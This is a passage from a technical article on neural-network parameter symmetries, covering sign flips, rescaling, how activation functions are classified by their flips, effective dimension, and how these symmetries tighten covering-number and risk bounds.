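so the feature drops by a at every input. For (2, −1, 3), the original feature rises from 0 to 3 and the flipped one from −3 to 0. Raising the output bias from c to c + a restores the output. The flip is thus a symmetry of the network, though it isn't a single-neuron symmetry in the strict sense. If the network has no output bias, a group of neurons can flip together only if their outgoing weights add up to zero.

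The same constant appears in Fukumizu's procedure for removing redundant neurons during training. When two sigmoid neurons with outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ have opposite incoming weights and biases, the procedure keeps the first neuron, changes its outgoing weight to a₁ − a₂, and adds a₂ to the output bias.

Subtracting 1/2 from the sigmoid removes the problem, because

s(z) − 1/2 = ½ tanh(z/2)

is odd, and the flip leaves the feature exactly as it was. No other constant works. With s(z) − k as the activation, the flip changes the feature by −a(1 − 2k), which is zero only for k = 1/2.

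Centring usually means subtracting the activation's mean over typical inputs. That mean is 1/2 if z and −z are equally likely, because s(z) and s(−z) then have the same mean and the two means add up to 1. This holds when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero and the neuron has no bias. A bias shifts z and breaks the symmetry. If w·x has a standard normal distribution and b = 1, the mean of s(z) is about 0.70. Using 0.70 as the centring constant for every neuron would leave a remainder of about 0.4a after a flip.

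If each neuron subtracts its own mean instead, the flip is exact for any distribution of inputs. A neuron with mean M has a flipped version with mean 1 − M, and s(−z) − (1 − M) = −(s(z) − M).

Centring does not change the effective dimension of a network that has an output bias. Bioli and colleagues rewrite a sigmoid network as a tanh network whose incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights are halved and whose output constant is larger by half the sum of the sigmoid network's outgoing weights. This change of parameters is linear and invertible, so irreducible sigmoid networks also have exactly 2^m · m! copies, and their dimension is their full parameter count. Centring does matter for definitions that apply to one neuron at a time. For example, Xodarev builds a symmetry group from sign and scale changes that preserve a single feature. The tanh flip is one of these changes, but the sigmoid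 flip qualifies only after centring at 1/2.

### Flips that leave a linear term

ReLU is neither odd nor even, and no constant can make it so. But ReLU and three smooth activations that resemble it all satisfy

σ(z) − σ(−z) = z

ReLU, SiLU, GELU and softplus all satisfy φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. For ReLU, one of the two terms on the left is always zero, and the other gives z. SiLU is z·s(z), where s is the logistic sigmoid, so the difference is z·s(z) + z·s(−z), which equals z because s(z) and s(−z) add up to 1. The same argument works for GELU, which is z·Φ(z), because the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ also satisfies Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1. For softplus, log(1 + e^z), the difference is the logarithm of (1 + e^z)/(1 + e^(−z)). This ratio simplifies to e^z, so its logarithm is z.

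The natural flip for these activations is the even one, from (w, b, a) to (−w, −b, a). The new feature is

a·σ(−z) = a·σ(z) − a(w·x + b)

so the flip subtracts an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. With (2, −1, 3), it subtracts 6x − 3. The output bias can absorb the constant, but the linear part needs somewhere else to go.

A skip connection from the input to the output adds a term v·x to the network, with its own trainable weights v. Changing v to v + aw and c to c + ab then undoes the effect of the flip. Every neuron can therefore flip independently, so a GELU network with a skip connection has the same 2^m sign choices as a tanh network.

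Without a skip connection, other neurons must cancel the linear part, as in Ramakrishnan's ReLU example, where the products aw of the flipped neurons sum to zero. This condition depends only on the identity above, so it also applies to GELU, SiLU and softplus. For typical weights, no group of neurons meets it, so these flips add no copies beyond the m! reorderings.

Two neurons can also act as a skip connection, because σ(u·x) − σ(−u·x) = u·x. If a network contains such a pair, we can flip any other neuron by changing u to u + aw in both neurons of the pair and adjusting the output bias.

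Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a one-input ReLU example in which even the constants cancel:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

This is a tent of height 1 above the interval from −1 to 1. The products aw are 1, −2 and 1, and the products ab are 1, 0 and −1. Both sets add up to zero, so all three neurons can reverse direction and still produce the same tent. Both networks need all three neurons, because the tent has three kinks and each neuron supplies only one. Rescaling and reordering cannot turn one network into the other, since all the incoming weights are positive in the original network and negative in the reversed one.

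The two networks have the same outputs, but their hidden neurons behave differently. At x = −2, all three neurons are off in the first network, while in the second they have the values 1, 2 and 3. This difference matters to researchers who compare networks with each other, or with brains, by how similarly the hidden neurons respond to different inputs. A common measure multiplies each neuron's responses to two inputs and adds up the products. Flipping a tanh neuron changes the sign of both responses, so each product stays the same. Reversing the tent's neurons, however, changes the measure but not the function.

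### Sorting activations by their flips

The affine remainder can only be a constant, as for the sigmoid, or a multiple of z, as for ReLU. Suppose that σ(−z) equals ±σ(z) plus an affine function of z. If the sign is plus, σ(z) − σ(−z) is affine and odd, so it is a multiple of z. If the sign is minus, σ(z) + σ(−z) is affine and even, so it is a constant.

Theiss and colleagues use these two cases to classify activations. They write each activation as the sum of an even part, (σ(z) + σ(−z))/2, and an odd part, (σ(z) − σ(−z))/2. An activation is "constant-odd" if its even part is constant and "even-linear" if its odd part is a multiple of z. They sort all 21 single-input activations in the neural-network module of JAX, a machine-learning library. The identity belongs to both classes. The other 20 are in the table, where s is the slope of leaky ReLU for negative inputs.

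| Class | Flip | Change in the feature | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-odd, constant 0 | (−w, −b, −a) | none | tanh, hard tanh, softsign |
| Constant-odd, constant 1/2 | (−w, −b, −a) | −a | sigmoid, hard sigmoid, sparse sigmoid |
| Even-linear, slope 1/2 | (−w, −b, a) | −a(w·x + b) | ReLU, GELU, SiLU, hard SiLU, softplus, log-sigmoid, sparseplus, squareplus |
| Even-linear, slope (1 + s)/2 | (−w, −b, a) | −(1 + s)a(w·x + b) | leaky ReLU |
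| Neither | – | – | ELU, CELU, SELU, Mish, ReLU6 |

The proof for GELU uses the exact formula, but JAX computes a tanh approximation by default. The approximation replaces Φ(z) with another function whose values at z and −z also add up to 1, so it satisfies the same identity.

ReLU6 is a less clear-cut member of the last row. The classification only considers reflections about z = 0, but a neuron with a bias can reflect about another point. ReLU6 equals 0 below zero, z from 0 to 6, and 6 above that, so it is symmetric about its midpoint at z = 3:

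ReLU6(6 − z) = 6 − ReLU6(z)

Changing (w, b, a) to (−w, 6 − b, −a) changes the feature only by the constant −6a, which the output bias can absorb. In a network with biases, ReLU6 therefore has a sign-flip symmetry, as the sigmoid does. Fukumizu and Amari allow for this kind of shift when they note that an affine transformation turns many common activations into odd or even ones.

No shift gives the other four activations a reflection symmetry. ELU, CELU and SELU are exactly straight for positive z and curved for negative z, so a reflection would have to map the curved side onto the straight one. Mish is curved on both sides, but it approaches its limiting line much faster on the right than on the left.

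## Which activation functions lose a dimension

ReLU neurons lose a dimension because of their rescaling symmetry, but tanh neurons don't, because their only symmetry is a sign flip. Solving an equation in one variable is enough to determine which group any other activation belongs to.

### Reducing the question to one variable

Suppose that two active neurons, (w, b, a) and (w′, b′, a′), have the same feature, so that

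a′·σ(w′·x + b′) = a·σ(w·x + b) for every x

Then w and w′ must be parallel. If they weren't, we could move x in a direction perpendicular to w but not to w′. The right-hand side would stay fixed while w′·x + b′ ran through every real number, so σ would have to be constant. Therefore w′ = λw for some non-zero number λ. Writing z for w·x + b and μ for b′ − λb turns the condition into

a′·σ(λz + μ) = a·σ(z) for every z

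The number of inputs no longer matters. Each pair (λ, μ) that solves this equation for some ratio a/a′ is a single-neuron symmetry, and different pairs take an active neuron to different settings. For ReLU, the solutions are all positive λ with μ = 0. For tanh, they are λ = ±1 with μ = 0. The orbit dimension is the number of independent directions in which λ and μ can vary, so it is at most two.

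In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) reach a similar equation by starting from a whole layer. They ask which invertible linear maps just before the activation can be undone by a linear map just after it. For any non-linear activation that is differentiable except at finitely many points, they prove that such a map can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by its own factor λ, which must satisfy σ(λz) = βσ(z) for some number β.

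They also applied a random transformation to the weights of one layer in a five-layer image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy dropped much less after a reordering with positive rescaling than after a random rotation. The later layers can exactly undo the reordering and rescaling, but not the rotation.

Their equation has no shift μ because they consider only linear maps, so it leaves out symmetries that change the bias by a fixed amount. The exponential has such a symmetry.

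### Solving for continuous families

The next steps are a derivation from the equation with the shift included, not a quoted theorem. Suppose the solutions include a continuous family λ(t), μ(t) that starts at λ = 1, μ = 0 when t = 0. Let r(t) be the ratio a/a′, so that

σ(λ(t)z + μ(t)) = r(t)·σ(z)

Differentiating at t = 0 gives

(pz + q)·σ′(z) = s·σ(z)

where p, q and s are the rates at which λ, μ and r start to change. Symmetries form a group, so we can choose the family to be one that repeats the same small step, and then p and q are not both zero.

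If p is not zero, let z₀ = −q/p and k = s/p. The equation becomes (z − z₀)σ′ = kσ, and its solutions are

- c₊(z − z₀)^k for z above z₀
- c₋(z₀ − z)^k for z below z₀

The constants c₊ and c₋ are independent because the factor in front of σ′ is zero at z₀, so the equation does not link the two sides of z₀. ReLU has z₀ = 0, k = 1, c₊ = 1 and c₋ = 0. If p is zero, the equation becomes σ′ = (s/q)σ, and its solution is the exponential σ(z) = Ce^(κz) with κ = s/q.

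So a neuron loses a dimension only if its activation is an exponential, or a power on each side of some centre z₀ with the same exponent on both sides. We can differentiate σ without assuming it is smooth, because scaling about z₀ moves every other point and multiplies σ by a smoothly changing factor, so σ must be smooth everywhere except z₀. ReLU can therefore have a kink at its centre, but hard tanh has two kinks and so has no continuous symmetry.

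The centre can be nonzero. For σ(z) = max(0, z − 1), the symmetry takes (w, b, a) to (αw, α(b − 1) + 1, a/α). This shifts the bias as well as scaling it, so the only solution to the equation of Godfrey and colleagues for this activation is λ = 1.

No non-constant activation loses two dimensions. If λ and μ could vary independently, σ would satisfy both zσ′ = s₁σ and σ′ = s₂σ for some constants s₁ and s₂. Then s₂z = s₁ wherever σ is not zero, which can hold on an interval only if both constants are zero. In that case σ′ is zero, so σ is constant except possibly at jumps, and it can't have jumps because a shift would move them. An ordinary neuron therefore has either d + 2 or d + 1 effective dimensions.

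Theiss and colleagues prove the case k = 1 with centre zero, which they describe as standard. Homogeneity gives σ(z) = zσ(1) for positive z and σ(z) = −zσ(−1) for negative z, so σ consists of two half-lines that meet at zero. Of the 21 JAX activations they sort, only ReLU, leaky ReLU and the identity have this form. They also observe that such a function is unbounded on any side where it is not zero. The same is true for every positive k, and exponentials are unbounded too. A negative k gives infinite values at the centre, and k = 0 gives a jump unless σ is constant. Any bounded, continuous, non-constant activation therefore keeps all d + 2 dimensions.

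A smooth activation σ can be tested against the differential equation by dividing it by its derivative. The equation requires σ/σ′ to have the form az + b, with a and b constant, wherever σ′ is not zero. The ratio is 1 for e^z and z/3 for z³, so both pass. It is 1 + e^z for the sigmoid, ½ sinh(2z) for tanh and tan z for sine, so all three fail.

An activation that fails can still have infinitely many symmetries. Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, classify continuous activations by the matrices they commute with. One of their classes contains functions that satisfy σ(bz) = bσ(z) for a fixed number b above 1 and its powers, but not necessarily for other factors. An example with b = 2 is the function that is zero for negative z and equals

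z·(2 + sin(2π log₂ z))

for positive z. Doubling z adds a full turn to the sine, so the function doubles. Multiplying z by 1.5 changes the sine, so the function does not simply grow by half. A neuron's orbit is then an endless sequence of separate points, and it has dimension zero. If the parameters have upper limits, only finitely many of these points are within reach, so the effect on a covering number is like that of a sign flip.

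### Eight activations compared

In the table, α is any positive number and μ any real number. The step function is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. The discrete column lists only changes that leave the feature unchanged without a compensating change to the output constant or other neurons.

| Activation | Continuous symmetry | Discrete symmetry | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | (αw, αb, a) | none | d + 1 |
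| ReLU | (αw, αb, a/α) | none | d + 1 |
| Squared ReLU | (αw, αb, a/α²) | none | d + 1 |
| z^k, for k = 2, 3, … | (αw, αb, a/α^k) | (−w, −b, (−1)^k·a) | d + 1 |
| e^z | (w, b + μ, ae^(−μ)) | none | d + 1 |
| Sine | none | (−w, −b, −a), (w, b + π, −a) | d + 2 |
| Tanh | none | (−w, −b, −a) | d + 2 |
| GELU | none | none | d + 2 |

The activations in the first four rows are powers with centre zero. Zhao and colleagues cover homogeneous activations of any positive degree k, dividing the outgoing weights by α^k. The step function is the limiting case k = 0, where the outgoing weight does not change because only the position and direction of the jump matter. For whole-number powers, Godfrey and colleagues allow any non-zero factor. Negative factors add a second branch to the orbit but not another dimension.

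Deng and colleagues write that continuous weight scaling requires positive homogeneity. That is right if homogeneity of any degree counts, but an exponential neuron loses its dimension without any scaling of w. Its feature is

a·e^(w·x + b) = (ae^b)·e^(w·x)

so b and a only matter through the product ae^b. A related redundancy appears in the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. Zhao and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to the weights of every score changes nothing. Every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The factor can depend on x, so this removes one dimension for every input to the softmax layer, and one more if the scores have biases. A classifier with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer loses 513 dimensions in this way, however many classes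 it has.

The sine keeps all d + 2 dimensions because its additional symmetry is periodic rather than continuous. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) lists it with tanh among the activations that allow sign flips. Adding π to the bias and reversing the sign of the outgoing weight also preserves the feature, since sin(z + π) = −sin(z), and repeating this gives infinitely many equivalent parameter settings. We can pick one by requiring b to lie between 0 and π and the first non-zero incoming weight to be positive. As with tanh, these conditions restrict the parameters' ranges but don't fix any parameter to a single value.

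GELU, zΦ(z), is zero only at z = 0, so the shift μ must be zero. Godfrey and colleagues show that the factor λ must be 1. Dividing by z leaves Φ(λz) = CΦ(z) for some constant C, and because Φ is increasing and approaches 1 for large z, C = 1 and therefore λ = 1. They also measured how far GELU is from being homogeneous when z has a standard normal distribution. For large λ, the root-mean-square difference between GELU(λz) and λGELU(z) is about 0.127λ, roughly a fifth of the root-mean-square size of λGELU(z), so a GELU neuron with inputs on this scale is not close to having ReLU's redundancy.

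The last column counts the dimensions each neuron loses on its own, but a group of neurons can lose more than the sum of these. With squaring, groups always do. If two neurons with activation z² both have outgoing weight 1, their features add up to z₁² + z₂², which doesn't change when we rotate the pair (z₁, z₂). Rescaling can bring any two outgoing weights of the same sign to a common value, so two such neurons lose three dimensions instead of two. This does not contradict the theorem of Godfrey and colleagues, which covers only maps that work for every choice of outgoing weights.

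With other activations, a group has extra freedom only at special settings. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* gives an example for ReLU capped at 1, which we can write as ρ:

ρ(z) = ½ρ(2z) + ½ρ(2z − 1)

Two neurons can have a continuous symmetry as a pair even if neither has one alone. This happens when each neuron produces half of one ramp, because the point where the halves meet can move along the ramp without changing it. The halves must have the same slope and meet exactly, and typical pairs of neurons don't meet these conditions.

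### Inputs that reach only part of the activation

The derivation assumes that z can take every real value. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* notes that restricting the inputs to a smaller set can enlarge the set of networks that compute a given function, but cannot shrink it. With restricted inputs, the differential equation has to hold only on the interval that z covers.

A ReLU neuron that is on for every input has the feature a(w·x + b), a linear function plus a constant. It loses one dimension to the usual rescaling and a second because the output constant c can compensate for a change in the bias. Changing b to b + β and c to c − aβ leaves the output the same. The sum of several such neurons is also a linear function plus a constant. With 10 inputs, five always-on neurons and the output constant have 61 parameters, but the function they compute is specified by only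 11 numbers.

ELU equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z, and its two halves allow different symmetries. If z stays positive, the neuron can be rescaled like ReLU. If z stays negative, adding μ to the bias and multiplying a by e^(−μ) changes the feature only by a constant, which c can absorb. When the inputs reach both sides, a symmetry must hold on both halves. Rescaling fails on the exponential half and the bias shift fails on the linear half, so the neuron keeps all d + 2 dimensions.

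### Gated units in language models

Many large language models use hidden units that multiply two functions of the input. The most common kind is SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes as standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. With a single output, one SwiGLU unit contributes

a·SiLU(g·x + b)·(u·x + v)

The first factor is the gate, with weights g and bias b. The second, often called the up branch, has weights u, bias v, and no activation. The unit has 2d + 3 parameters.

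Because the up branch is linear, we can multiply u and v by any non-zero number γ and divide a by γ without changing the output. For example, with one input, (u, v, a) = (3, 1, 4) and (−6, −2, −2) both give (12x + 4) times the gate. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves this channel by channel, including the biases. The gradients for the up weights and for the outgoing weights change, scaling in opposite directions. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the symmetry for any invertible diagonal matrix, which allows negative factors. The orbit is one-dimensional and has two branches, one for each sign of γ.

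*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that a SwiGLU layer has one rescaling per hidden channel, the same number as a ReLU layer, because SiLU is not homogeneous and the gate's weights therefore cannot be rescaled.

A typical unit has no other symmetry of its own. Its output is zero exactly where g·x + b = 0 or u·x + v = 0. If g and u are not parallel, these are two different boundaries, and an equivalent unit must have the same two. The gate and the other branch cannot swap boundaries, because that would require SiLU(z)/z to be constant, which it isn't. Each branch can therefore only be rescaled, and the gate's scale factor must be 1. The effective dimension is 2d + 2.

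ReGLU replaces SwiGLU's SiLU with ReLU, so its gate can be rescaled by any positive factor independently of the up branch. A ReGLU unit therefore loses two dimensions, which an ordinary neuron never does. GEGLU, which uses a GELU gate, loses one, like SwiGLU.

*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that reordering the hidden units in any of these layers preserves the layer's output if each unit's gate, up and outgoing weights move together, but that general rotations of the hidden units do not preserve it.

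The reduction in dimension is small, as in other wide networks. In a transformer, each unit's input and output vectors have the same length. If that length is 4,096 and there are no biases, one SwiGLU unit has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, and rescaling makes one of them redundant.

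## From fewer dimensions to tighter risk bounds

The risk bound of order D log n / n, for D free parameters and n examples, comes from counting how many balls are needed to cover the set of functions a network can compute. Deng and colleagues do this count for ReLU networks and prove that D can be the effective dimension instead of the number of parameters.

The architecture is fixed and has S parameters, each between −B and B. The inputs are also bounded. As before, the distance between two functions is their largest difference over all these inputs (the uniform norm of the difference). The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε, each centred on a function in the class, that cover the class. Without the limit on the parameters, no finite number of balls would be enough, because the output constant alone could take any value.

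Let H be the number of independently rescalable neurons or channels, as before, and let G be the number of ways to reorder the neurons within their layers. For hidden layers of widths d₁, …, d_L, G is the product d₁!·d₂!·…·d_L!. The main theorem is

N(ε) ≤ (C/ε)^(S − H) / G

for every ε up to 2B, provided that B is at least 1. It covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. The constant C does not depend on ε. For a fully connected network with d₀ inputs,

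C = 12(L + 1)·R·(2B)^(L + 2)·d₀d₁⋯d_L

where R is the size of the largest input coordinate, or 1 if that is larger. Taking logarithms gives a bound on the metric entropy:

log N(ε) ≤ (S − H)·log(C/ε) − log G

One example is a small network with one input and ten ReLU neurons, where the input and all parameters lie between −1 and 1. Each neuron has three parameters (w, b and a) and the network has one output constant, so S = 31, H = 10 and S − H = 21. The ten neurons can be ordered in G = 10! = 3,628,800 ways.

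### From the cube to its faces

The parameter settings of a network fill a cube with S dimensions, but rescaling makes most of this cube unnecessary. For example, doubling w and b and halving a turns a neuron with (w, b, a) = (0.5, −0.25, 0.8) into one with (1, −0.5, 0.4), which has the same feature and has w at its upper limit. Any neuron whose w and b are not both zero can be rescaled by multiplying w and b by the factor that brings the one with the larger absolute value to 1 or −1, and dividing a by the same factor. This factor is at least 1, so the outgoing weight a does not grow and stays within its limits.

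We therefore only need neurons with w = ±1 or b = ±1. These settings form four of the six faces of the neuron's three-dimensional cube, and each face has two dimensions. (A neuron with w = b = 0 always outputs zero, which adds one more case.) Each neuron loses one dimension, so a network with ten neurons goes from 31 dimensions to 21.

In a deep network without shortcuts, one can set the neurons' factors layer by layer from input to output, as when giving the incoming weights unit length. Residual networks are harder because their shortcuts tie the factors of different layers together. Deng and colleagues solve the general case as a shortest-path problem in which each parameter θ has length log(B/|θ|), which is zero when |θ| equals its limit B. The logarithm of a neuron's factor is the length of the shortest path to that neuron from an input or a bias.

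This choice works because the shortest path to a neuron cannot be longer than the shortest path to any neuron that feeds it plus the length of the connecting weight. This inequality means that the rescaled weight is at most B in magnitude. For the last weight on a shortest path, the two sides are equal, so that weight has magnitude exactly B. Every neuron that the input or a bias can reach therefore has an incoming parameter equal to B or −B.

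Next, we place a grid on the faces. In the example, shifting every parameter by at most δ changes the output by at most 41δ. Each neuron contributes at most 2δ through its outgoing weight, because its activation never exceeds 2, and at most another 2δ through w and b. The output constant contributes at most δ. To keep the output within 0.01, every parameter must have a grid value within 0.01/41 of it, which takes 4,100 values between −1 and 1.

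A grid on the full cube has 4,100³¹ points, a number whose logarithm is 257.9. On the faces, each pair (w, b) has only 4 × 4,100 + 1 = 16,401 possible values instead of 4,100², or about 16.8 million. The ten outgoing weights and the output constant still have 4,100 values each. The total is 16,401¹⁰ × 4,100¹¹ points, and its logarithm is 188.6.

### One ball for each orbit

The grid is the same for every neuron in a layer, so reordering the neurons of a grid point gives another grid point. Both points define the same function, so one ball is enough for the whole orbit of reorderings. If every orbit had 10! points, the number of balls would fall by a factor of exactly 10!.

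Some orbits are smaller, because swapping two identical neurons changes nothing. Burnside's lemma, a standard result about groups, gives the exact count even so. The number of orbits equals the average, over all reorderings, of the number of grid points that a reordering leaves in place. With two neurons that have Z possible settings each, doing nothing leaves all Z² pairs in place and the swap leaves only the Z pairs in which both neurons are the same, so there are (Z² + Z)/2 orbits. For Z = 100, that is 5,050 orbits, slightly more than half of the 10,000 grid points.

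For a layer of q neurons, the same calculation gives at most

Z(Z + 1)(Z + 2)⋯(Z + q − 1) / q!

orbits, which is close to Z^q/q! when Z is much larger than q². In the example, Z is 16,401 and q is 10, so the excess over an exact division by 10! is at most about 0.3 percent. Reordering lowers the logarithm from 188.6 to 173.5.

### Why the exponent cannot be smaller

The grid shows that a certain number of balls is enough, but a different cover might need far fewer. To rule this out, Deng and colleagues use a packing, which is a set of functions that are all more than 2ε apart. No ball of radius ε can contain two of them, so the covering number is at least the size of the packing.

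In the example, we can easily find a packing with the right exponent. A small change in a neuron's slope adds a multiple of a hinge to the output. A small move of its kink adds, to first order, a multiple of a step, and a change in the output constant adds a constant. If the kinks of the ten neurons lie at ten different points inside the input range, none of these 21 functions (ten hinges, ten steps and one constant) is a linear combination of the others, so we can choose 21 inputs at which the outputs respond in 21 independent ways.

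Near this setting, changing the 21 numbers changes at least one of the 21 outputs by a proportional amount. A local grid with spacing proportional to ε therefore gives on the order of (1/ε)²¹ functions that are more than 2ε apart.

Most of the general proof consists of finding suitable weights for every architecture whose hidden layers all have at least two channels. Deng and colleagues choose the weights so that each neuron switches on or off at points where no other neuron does. At such a point only that neuron's derivatives jump, which separates them from all the others. This gives a lower bound of the form (c/ε)^(S − H) for every ε up to 2B, so S − H is the exact exponent for each fixed architecture.

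The constants c and C may be very far apart, and how c depends on the architecture is not explicit. The two bounds give the same growth rate for the covering number as ε shrinks, but they leave a wide range for its value at ε = 0.01.

### Generic identifiability

This lower bound doesn't contain the factor 1/G because the packing lies in a small neighbourhood of one setting. Reordering the neurons leads far outside that neighbourhood, so the packing gives no information about reordered copies.

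To bring G into the lower bound, Deng and colleagues measure the volume of the whole class of functions. They divide the faces of the cube into small pieces and add up the (S − H)-dimensional volume of the functions that each piece produces. This total counts a function once for every setting on the faces that computes it. If almost every function has exactly G such settings, the true volume is the total divided by G. One ball of radius ε covers a volume of at most a fixed multiple of ε^(S − H), so as ε goes to zero, the covering number is at least of order (1/G)(1/ε)^(S − H).

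The count is exactly G when the architecture is generically identifiable. A setting is non-degenerate if the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters have rank S − H, the highest possible. An architecture is generically identifiable if, for almost every non-degenerate setting, any other non-degenerate setting with the same function differs from it only by reordering and positive rescaling.

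Networks with one hidden layer satisfy this condition. The function's kinks and the changes in slope at them determine every neuron except for its direction. Reversing several neurons together requires the cancellation in Ramakrishnan's example, which occurs in almost no setting.

The question is open for deeper networks. Grillo and Montúfar found a region without extra redundancy, which is weaker than showing that there is none almost everywhere. They also found regions with additional continuous redundancy, but these are not counterexamples, because such redundancy lowers the rank of the derivatives and the definition already excludes those settings. A counterexample would have to involve separate non-degenerate settings that happen to compute the same function.

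Even then, part of the result would hold. If almost every function came from at most k unrelated orbits of non-degenerate settings, the lower bound would have a factor of 1/(kG) instead of 1/G. The upper bound would still have a factor of 1/G, because it relies only on reordering preserving the function.

### Counting sign flips the same way

Orbit counting also works for tanh networks. The count in this paragraph and the next is derived by the method above and is not a published theorem. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons has S = m(d + 2) + 1 parameters. A tanh neuron cannot be rescaled, so the grid has to fill the whole cube, with K values for each parameter. If K is even and the values are placed symmetrically around zero, then zero is not on the grid, and a sign flip always moves a neuron to a different grid setting. The K^(d + 2) grid settings of a neuron therefore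 form M = K^(d + 2)/2 pairs with equal features.

Choosing m neurons without regard to order, with repeats allowed, gives M(M + 1)⋯(M + m − 1)/m! possibilities. On a fine grid this is very nearly M^m/m!, so the total number of balls is about

K^S / (2^m·m!)

Its logarithm is S log K − m log 2 − log m!. As ε shrinks, K grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the last two terms stay fixed. For ten neurons, the sign flips subtract 6.9 and the reorderings subtract 15.1.

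The exponent S cannot be improved here. By Fukumizu's theorem, irreducible networks of this kind have S independent derivatives, so the packing argument gives order (1/ε)^S functions more than 2ε apart. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) shows that reorderings and sign changes also generate a finite group in deeper tanh networks. It also proves that evaluating a network at suitable inputs identifies its parameters up to this group if the parameters satisfy a full-rank condition.

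The bounds are less settled for hard tanh, ReLU6 and other piecewise-linear activations with several breakpoints. For fully connected networks, Deng and colleagues prove an upper bound with exponent S and a factor 1/G. Their lower bound only has the exponent (S − H)/7, or (S − H)/4 if all hidden widths are even, and it requires at least four neurons in each hidden layer and a large enough B. They prove it by building each ReLU neuron from two neurons with the original activation. This halves the width of each hidden layer, so a weight matrix between two hidden layers keeps only a quarter of its weights. A setting with S independent derivatives would raise the lower exponent to S, and their numerical experiments suggest that such settings exist.

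### How large the saving is

The next table gives the leading term of the metric entropy for ten neurons and one input, omitting the constant C. This term is the number of dimensions times log(1/ε), minus the logarithm of the number of copies.

| Symmetries used | Dimensions | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 142.8 | 285.5 |
| Reordering | 31 | 127.7 | 270.4 |
| Reordering and sign flips (tanh) | 31 | 120.7 | 263.5 |
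| Rescaling (ReLU) | 21 | 96.7 | 193.4 |
| Rescaling and reordering (ReLU) | 21 | 81.6 | 178.3 |

At ε = 0.01, rescaling saves 46 by lowering the leading term from 143 to 97. Reordering saves 15.1, and sign flips would save 6.9. Only the saving from rescaling grows as ε shrinks.

The full grid count was 257.9 before accounting for either symmetry and 173.5 after accounting for both. The constant therefore contributes more than half of the final figure. It does not cancel the benefit of rescaling, because the constant is also raised to the power S − H. Rescaling reduces the grid count by 69 instead of 46, because the grid spacing has to be finer than ε.

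Reordering can save more than rescaling in a wide layer if ε is not too small. The neurons in a single hidden layer of 128 can be ordered in 128! ways, or about 4 × 10²¹⁵. Rescaling divides the leading term of the covering number by another 10²⁵⁶ at ε = 0.01, but only by 10¹²⁸ at ε = 0.1. The two savings are equal when ε is about 1/48. By Stirling's formula, they are equal near ε = e/H for a layer of H neurons, where e ≈ 2.718. If ε is set to 1/n, as in the risk bounds, rescaling saves more once the number of examples exceeds roughly a third of the number of neurons.

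Both savings can still be tiny compared with the total. Rescaling removes m of the m(d + 2) + 1 parameters in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a fraction close to 1/(d + 2). With one input, that is about a third. A network with ten neurons and 784 inputs, one for each pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit, has 7,861 parameters. Rescaling removes ten of them, about 0.13 percent, and lowers the leading term at ε = 0.01 from 36,201 to 36,155. The difference is again 46, because the absolute saving depends only on the number of neurons and ε.

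Width has the same effect in a deep network. A neuron that receives W weights and a bias has W + 1 incoming parameters but only one scale. If every layer has width W, rescaling removes about one parameter in W + 1, which is 0.1 percent at a width of 1,000. The logarithm of G is also comparatively small, because it grows like LW log W while the leading term grows like LW² log(1/ε).

Convolutional layers follow the same rule, with channels in place of neurons. A 3 × 3 filter on a greyscale image has nine weights and a bias, so rescaling removes a tenth of the layer's parameters. With 64 input channels, each filter has 577 parameters, and rescaling removes less than 0.2 percent of them. The relative reduction is largest in networks that are narrow or sparsely connected.

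### Two earlier covering bounds

In *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, Guohao Shen picks one setting from each orbit by requiring the biases in every layer to be in descending order. This keeps 1/G of the cube's volume, and the resulting bound has the form (C/ε)^S/G. The bound applies to any activation whose slope is bounded over the range of its inputs, including tanh and the sigmoid, for which the theorem of Deng and colleagues does not hold.

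Shen also rewrites the bound with Stirling's formula. If all hidden layers have width d, it becomes

(C′/ε)^S·d^(S − U)

where U is the number of hidden neurons. This looks much like the later result, because U equals H in a fully connected network. But S − U is the exponent of the width, and 1/ε still has the exponent S.

Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, address a different question: how the entropy depends on width and depth. For fully connected ReLU networks of width W and depth L, they prove upper and lower bounds that are both constant multiples of

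W²L·log((W + 1)^L·B^L/ε)

The lower bound requires W and L to be at least 60. The upper bound comes from rounding every weight to a fixed number of binary digits and counting the networks that remain, without using any symmetry.

The upper bound holds with a constant of 30. For the lower bound, Ou and Bölcskei pack piecewise-linear functions with only about W²L/24,000 breakpoints, so the two constants differ by several orders of magnitude. Rescaling a network of width 60 or more removes less than 2 percent of its parameters, which is too small a change to matter when the bounds are this loose.

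The formula of Deng and colleagues contains the large term (S − H) log C, and their own lower bound does not show whether this term is necessary or a by-product of the proof. Since log C contains the logarithms of all the layer widths, the term grows like W²L² log W in a network of constant width. The lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei, however, grows at the same rate when ε is fixed, so wide and deep networks do have an entropy of that order. At moderate ε, this term is much larger than anything the symmetries remove.

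### From entropy to risk

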